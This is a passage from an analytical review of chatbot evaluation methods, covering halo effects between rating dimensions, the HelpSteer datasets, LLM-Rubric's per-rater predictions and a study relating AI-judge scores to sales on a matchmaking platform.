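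The researchers' percentages are based on only 48–59 responses per condition, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be due to chance. The conclusion doesn't depend on that rise. The authoritative responses weren't clearly more accurate, so accuracy can't explain why workers reported fewer errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing, which may have biased their checks.

The instructions also changed more than the tone. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and workers rated assertive responses as more complex. Rewriting the same facts in two tones would isolate assertiveness better. Even so, this is the most direct evidence here that style can distort a score for substance. In a chatbot study, ratings of factuality and of a dimension such as persuasiveness would rise together even if the more confident chatbot made more mistakes.

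### Separate tasks and separate raters

A careful definition doesn't seem to be enough to prevent leakage between dimensions. Hosking and colleagues told workers to judge each error separately and gave an example of the mistake to avoid, but workers still made it. The study had no comparison group that worked without this warning, so it is hard to say whether the warning helped at all.

A stronger measure is to collect ratings for each dimension in a separate task. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a text generation competition that did this. Systems had to express a given set of facts in words. Workers rated quality with the facts visible, and rated naturalness in a separate task with the facts hidden. The organisers cite earlier studies as evidence that this keeps the correlation between the two ratings low.

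Hiding the facts a text should convey probably matters as much as separating the rating tasks, because workers who can't see those facts can't lower the text's naturalness score for getting them wrong. Chatbot researchers could likewise hide the conversation when they ask raters about a reply's fluency. Raters would still need the conversation to judge consistency or relevance.

In Sunkavalli's essay study, separating the tasks roughly halved the AI judges' estimated halo effect. This may work less well with human raters, because they remember their earlier answers.

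Using different raters for each dimension avoids that problem. Hosking and colleagues tested something similar by collecting overall scores from people who had just checked the response for errors and from people who had never seen the list of errors. For almost every kind of error, the error reports correlated more strongly with the first group's overall scores. The researchers attribute this to priming, meaning that looking for particular errors made people care more about them. A rater's general impression of the response would have the same effect if it influenced both judgements. Both are reasons to use separate groups when a researcher wants independent scores. However, the test compared errors with overall quality, and none of these studies tried it on two dimensions such as fluency and consistency.

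Using separate raters for each dimension is expensive. With five dimensions and five raters for each, 25 people have to read every conversation instead of five. It also can't remove the effect of an impression that most people share, such as trust in a confident chatbot.

### Smaller units and shorter questionnaires

Finch and colleagues found that the graded dimensions overlapped less when they tested ABC-Eval, in which raters judge one response at a time. This is plausible because a rater looking at a single reply can see that it is fluent but contradicts the previous one, whereas after 30 turns the rater mostly remembers a general impression.

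Müller and colleagues recommend asking about fewer dimensions, but they didn't test whether this reduces halo. In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) tested whether a shorter questionnaire gives similar scores. In their first study, hundreds of people rated German summaries and translations on about 20 pairs of adjectives, such as precise–vague and simple–complicated. Factor analysis reduced these to four factors for each kind of text. In a second study, people rated texts on only one pair per factor, and these ratings correlated at around 0.8 with those from the first.

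The short version loses little and saves raters a lot of time. But the correlation of 0.8 shows only that each short score resembles its longer counterpart, not that the four scores differ from one another. Two of the four factors for each kind of text rested on a single pair of adjectives, which is weak evidence that they are separate dimensions. The texts also weren't conversations.

Shortening a questionnaire can also remove the wrong questions. Zhang and colleagues reduced FED's ten dimensions to three for their automatic measure, and one of their rules was to keep dimensions that correlated above 0.75 with overall quality. That rule suits a measure meant to predict overall quality, but it is less useful for finding out what is wrong with a chatbot, because it favours the dimensions that are hardest to separate from the general impression. They left out inquisitiveness and consistency,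 which overlapped least with the rest. A researcher with room for only four questions would do better to merge coherence with understanding and keep a question about contradictions.

These remedies have never been compared on the same conversations. A study could add spelling mistakes to half of the replies, leave the facts unchanged, and randomly assign raters to ordinary questionnaires, separate tasks, separate raters or turn-level questions. Fluency scores should fall in every group. The better a design separates the two dimensions, the less the scores for factual accuracy will fall.

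## How dimension scores relate to overall quality

Developers can use separate dimension scores mainly to find out what is wrong with a chatbot, to predict how satisfied people will be overall, or to rank chatbots by a weighted total. Overlap between dimensions matters most for finding faults. If engagingness and consistency always fall together, the scores can't show which one to fix, but they may still predict satisfaction well.

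### Equal totals, opposite repairs

In this invented example, two chatbots have the same average score.

| | Consistency | Engagingness | Equal weights | 70% consistency | 70% engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 4.6 | 3.0 | 3.80 | 4.12 | 3.48 |
| Chatbot B | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.80 | 3.48 | 4.12 |

Chatbot A never contradicts itself, but people find it boring. Chatbot B is enjoyable to talk to, but it asks how a user's dog is doing after the user has said the dog died. A developer who saw only the 3.80 would not know which problem to fix, and the fix for B would not improve A.

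The weights alone determine which chatbot ranks first. A bank would probably choose chatbot A and a companionship app would probably choose chatbot B, and neither would be wrong. The weights in a total score therefore need a justification, such as what users prefer or what the chatbot is supposed to achieve.

### HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

Two NVIDIA datasets show how much the relationship between dimensions and overall quality can change in a year. NVIDIA built them to train reward models, which predict human ratings. For the original dataset, *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 US raters scored 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. All the responses came from one model with 43 billion parameters.

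Its successor, HelpSteer2, has 21,362 responses. People wrote 5.9% of them, and several generations of models wrote the rest. About 1,000 raters took part, and at least three scored each response, compared with one in HelpSteer (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*). The table shows how each dimension correlated with helpfulness, which served as the overall rating. The last two columns show how many points higher helpfulness was, on average, when the dimension was one point higher. These figures are calculated from the published correlations and standard deviations.

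| Dimension | Correlation, 2023 | Correlation, 2024 | Standard deviation, 2023 | Standard deviation, 2024 | Helpfulness per point, 2023 | Helpfulness per point, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

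In HelpSteer, the four dimensions together explained 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explained 72.7% (0.8525²), so the other three added only about 0.3 percentage points. Each still made a statistically significant contribution, but with 37,120 responses even a tiny contribution would be significant.

### What changed between the two

Coherence's correlation with helpfulness fell between 2023 and 2024 because the newer models were nearly always coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4, while helpfulness varied more than before. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation for coherence. The fall does not show that raters had stopped caring about coherence, since a one-point difference in coherence went with a larger difference in helpfulness in 2024 than in 2023.

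They interpret the lower correlations for complexity and verbosity differently, as a sign that these qualities influenced raters less. That explanation fits verbosity, where the difference in helpfulness per point fell from 0.27 to 0.10, but not complexity, where it rose slightly. Verbosity may have mattered less because responses had grown from about 500 characters to 1,500. More detail usually helps when most answers are terse, but it can help or annoy once they are a reasonable length. If the best length is in the middle, the correlation can be close to zero even though length matters a good deal.

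The correlation for correctness may have risen for several reasons. The 2024 responses came from weaker and stronger models, which widened the spread of correctness scores. The wider spread alone would have raised the correlation from 0.85 to about 0.90, if the link between the two scores and the scatter around it had stayed the same. Using several raters per response also reduces random error. Raters now scored two responses to the same prompt one after the other, which may have encouraged them to exaggerate the differences. The team and its contractor discarded about half of all annotations, partly for disagreement about helpfulness.

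The instructions changed less. Both editions describe the five scores for helpfulness and correctness in almost the same words, although the team clarified edge cases during the second collection. The prompts were quite different, since HelpSteer's were long business tasks, such as summarising a supplied document, while most of HelpSteer2's came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Because so much changed at once, we can't tell from the two datasets how much each change contributed.

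Some of the 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness probably comes from the raters' general impressions. In HelpSteer2, agreement between raters (weighted kappa) was 0.79 for both dimensions. If that is the reliability of one rater, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.92. The correlation could then be at most about 0.92 if raters' errors on the two dimensions were independent. The observed 0.94 is slightly higher, which suggests that a rater who overrated a response's helpfulness also tended to overrate its correctness.

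### Is correctness still worth asking about?

With a correlation of 0.94, correctness is redundant for some purposes. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the follow-up that added pairwise choices, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on all five scores and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model picked the better response in 93.0% of cases on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 tasks, compared with 92.4% for the other. The difference is small enough to be chance, but adding the other four scores clearly didn't help much. The newest dataset in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), drops the scores. Raters instead said which of two responses was better and by how much, then gave a reason in a sentence or two.

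A developer looking for faults has more reason to keep the question, because a high correlation can hide a small number of serious cases. Suppose that helpfulness and correctness scores were identical except for some responses that raters found perfectly helpful and completely wrong, which would be the most worrying kind in a medical chatbot. With the spread of scores in HelpSteer2, about 1.2% of responses, or roughly 250 in the dataset, could be like this and the correlation would still be 0.94.

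This is a worst case, and the real differences seem to be mostly milder. Correctness averaged 0.10 points higher than helpfulness, so raters more often found a response correct but not quite what the user wanted. In one example from the guidelines, the user asks whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, yes or no. The reply "No" gets a 4 on both dimensions. "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" also gets a 4 for correctness but only a 3 for helpfulness, because the user asked for one word.

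The bigger problem is that "correctness" in these datasets requires a response to cover everything the user asked for as well as be accurate, which overlaps with being helpful. In one of HelpSteer's examples, the user asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the response copies the passage's first sentence. That sentence is accurate, but the response gets only a 1 for correctness and a 0 for helpfulness.

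HelpSteer2's raters also had checkboxes for "contains incorrect information" and "key information is missing". These are more useful than the correctness score for fixing a chatbot, because they tell the developer which of the two problems occurred. It makes sense to keep the box for incorrect information and to have someone look up the facts, since confident wording makes raters overlook errors.

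HelpSteer's training experiments are weaker evidence for keeping correctness. Training a chatbot without the correctness scores lowered its result on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness marked by GPT-4, from 7.54 to 6.92 out of 10. That was the largest drop for any single dimension, but leaving out any of the others also lowered the result, to between 7.07 and 7.17. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, leaving out verbosity lowered the result from 0.561 to 0.522, while leaving out correctness lowered it only to 0.547. There is no obvious reason why verbosity scores would make a model more truthful, so at least some of these differences are probably noise.

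### Weights found by searching

HelpSteer2 also combined its dimension scores into a total, because training requires a single number for each response. The total was 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, calculated from scores predicted by a reward model. For the RewardBench test, HelpSteer2 added 0.55 × complexity and subtracted 0.4 × verbosity.

Verbosity has a negative weight, although its correlation with helpfulness was slightly positive. The two can differ because the weight reflects a change in verbosity while the other scores stay the same. If two answers are equally correct, coherent and complex, the shorter one gets the higher total.

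The team chose the weights by searching for the values that gave the best results on RewardBench, so the weights are fitted to that test and don't estimate what raters care about. The split between helpfulness and correctness is also close to arbitrary, because the two scores correlate at 0.94 and moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the total.

Dimensions with equal weights can still affect the total by different amounts. Correctness scores in HelpSteer2 had about twice the standard deviation of coherence scores, so in a simple sum correctness would contribute nearly four times as much variance. Standardising the scores first would fix this, but would also magnify the noise in the coherence scores, on which raters agreed much less (0.43).

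### Asking for the overall score

How well dimension scores predict the overall score also depends on the wording of the overall question. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) had participants score five dimensions based on USR, then asked, "Given your answers above, what is your overall impression of this utterance?" Participants who take this literally will roughly average the scores they just gave. The dimensions would then predict the overall score well, even if the participants' real opinion depended on something the questionnaire left out.

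Asking for the overall score first avoids this, but participants may then adjust the dimension scores to match. It is safer to get the overall score from different people, or from something the participants do later, such as returning to the chatbot.

### LLM-Rubric: a different formula for each rater

A single set of weights doesn't reflect differences in what people want. Ann may forgive a long answer if it cites its sources, while Ben may ignore citations and resent the extra reading. LLM-Rubric, a method first published in 2024, allows for such differences by predicting each rater's satisfaction separately.

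Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, tested it on chatbots that answer questions about Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. They wrote eight questions about qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of citations, and one about the user's overall satisfaction, from 1 to 4. GPT-3.5 reads a conversation and gives a probability for each possible answer to each question. A small neural network then turns these probabilities into a prediction of how a particular person would answer. Its first step is

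$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma\big((W + W^a)\,\mathbf{x}\big)$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}$ lists GPT-3.5's probabilities (plus a constant), $W$ holds the weights that all raters share, and $W^a$ holds the adjustments for rater $a$. The function $\sigma$ keeps the results within a fixed range. Later steps have the same form, with shared weights and personal adjustments.

For the training data, 24 professional raters read and rated 250 artificial conversations, with three raters for each. Quality checks left 741 sets of ratings, or about 31 per rater. For the final test, 13 of the same raters held 223 conversations with the chatbots and rated each conversation. The table shows the results for this final test. The error is the root mean square error, a typical distance between predicted and actual satisfaction that gives extra weight to large misses.

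| Prediction based on | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same guess every time | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-3.5's satisfaction answer | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5's satisfaction answer, adjusted to each rater | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5's nine answers, no personal adjustments | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5's nine answers, with personal adjustments (LLM-Rubric) | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| LLM-Rubric plus the rater's own answers to the other eight questions | 0.29 | 0.72 |

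GPT-3.5's direct estimates of how satisfied the user was were less accurate than guessing the same number every time. A method that used all nine answers and adjusted to each rater had roughly half the error of that constant guess. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that this method explains about three-quarters of the variation in satisfaction.

That conclusion doesn't fit the correlations. On the artificial conversations, the constant guess also had an error of 0.82, while LLM-Rubric's predictions had an error of 0.396 and a correlation of 0.401 with the ratings. A correlation that low means the predictions can explain at most 16% of the variation in the ratings (0.401²), which would put the error at 0.75 or more. The reported error and correlation therefore can't both describe the same pooled ratings. One may have been calculated separately for each rater. The order of the methods is more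 trustworthy than the size of the improvement, because LLM-Rubric beats the version without personal adjustments on both measures.

### Personal weights or personal strictness?

The personal adjustments can capture differences in how raters weigh the dimensions, or differences in how strictly they use the 1–4 scale when they agree about what matters.

Hashemi and colleagues ran a test that helps to separate personal weights from differences in severity. They gave the network each rater's own answers to the other eight questions. Removing the personal adjustments raised the error from 0.289 to 0.389. Rescaling the common formula's predictions to match how each rater used the scale brought the error back down to 0.302, recovering almost nine-tenths of the lost accuracy. Rescaling recovered only half of the lost correlation (0.58 to 0.65, with 0.72 for the full version), so there is some sign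 of personal weights as well. But most of the reduction in error seems to come from adjusting for severity, which simpler methods can also do.

A larger study found even less benefit from personal information. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how important seven qualities were to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. They predicted which of two responses to the same prompt a person would rate higher. Personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better model of what people in general prefer.

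Both results make sense if people differ mainly in severity, since a person's severity cancels out when they compare two responses. The PRISM participants also had a median of only six conversations each, too few to estimate anyone's weights well. Chen and colleagues did find stable differences between people, especially in how much they rewarded length.

Asking people how much weight they give each dimension is only partly useful. PRISM participants who said they valued a quality preferred models that other people perceived as strong on it. The survey had no question about length, though, and length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature the researchers measured. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher out of 100. Specific requests were more informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded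 length less in later ones. A company that wants to personalise a chatbot would do better to note such requests than to ask users how much they value creativity.

### Checking the scores against sales

Satisfaction is itself a rating, so predicting it from dimension scores means predicting one rating from others. A company usually wants a result after the conversation, such as a solved problem or a sale. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether dimension scores were related to sales on a Chinese matchmaking platform, where consultants sell memberships to parents looking for a partner for their adult child.

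The study used 60 conversations between human consultants and parents, 25 of which had led to a payment. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions. The table shows how the scores correlated with payment.

| Dimension | Weight in total | Correlation with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 20% | 0.37 |
| Pacing (when to press on and when to wait) | 20% | 0.35 |
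| Empathy | 20% | 0.18 |
| Accuracy about the product | 10% | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 15% | 0.14 |
| Fit with the brand | 5% | 0.14 |
| Remembering the conversation | 10% | 0.02 |
| Weighted total | 100% | 0.27 |

Only the top two correlations were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The total score had a weaker correlation than either of them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the total including dimensions unrelated to sales, especially memory. They call the total equal-weighted, although its weights range from 5% to 20%. With truly equal weights, the correlation was 0.23.

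Memory can't be the main reason the total correlated weakly with payment, because it made up only 10% of the total. Chen and colleagues tried a version that gave pacing 40% of the weight, and it correlated with payment at 0.33 with memory included and 0.35 without it. The four other weak dimensions made up half of the original total and probably lowered the correlation more. Even the best version correlated with payment no more strongly than the single score for finding out what the parent needs.

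These estimates are uncertain because they come from only 60 conversations. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.57 for the strongest dimension and from about −0.25 to 0.27 for memory. Memory could therefore be as closely related to sales as the total appears to be. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the total was significantly worse than its best parts. They did choose new weights using three-quarters of the conversations and test them on the rest. The new weights beat equal ones in three of four rounds, but each round tested only 15 conversations.

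They also argue that any judge, human or AI, would have found memory irrelevant. This doesn't follow, because no human scored the conversations. If Claude judged memory badly, the noise in its scores could by itself bring a correlation close to zero.

The link between pacing and sales may also exist because a parent's willingness to buy affects the pacing. A parent who already wants to buy never says no, so the consultant has no refusal to ignore. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only a randomised trial could show whether better pacing increases sales.

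Comparing quality scores by sales outcome can mislead, as it did in their pilot of 14 conversations. Conversations that led to a sale had lower quality scores on average, mostly because of a difference between people and an AI agent. Human consultants made all three sales, while the AI agent, which had a high score for memory, held ten of the other conversations. The pattern reversed in the larger study, which included only people.

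Other companies shouldn't copy the 40% weight for pacing. It comes from conversations about an emotional, expensive purchase at one company in one culture, and the study hasn't shown that it applies even to the platform's own AI agent. In technical support, memory could easily matter more than pacing, since customers dislike repeating their order number. Companies can reuse the procedure by comparing each dimension with the outcome they care about, then testing the resulting weights on new conversations.

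They also have to choose the right outcome to predict. Among a set of the platform's successful conversations, half later showed some breakdown in the parent's trust, and 43% mentioned a refund. Weights tuned to predict payment could give higher scores to the pressure that led to these regrets.

On the platform, a high total doesn't make up for a safety failure. In a later test of two versions of the company's AI agent, the version with the higher total (2.99 against 2.91) failed to recognise a polite refusal in one of the safety scenarios, so the company rejected it and approved the other.
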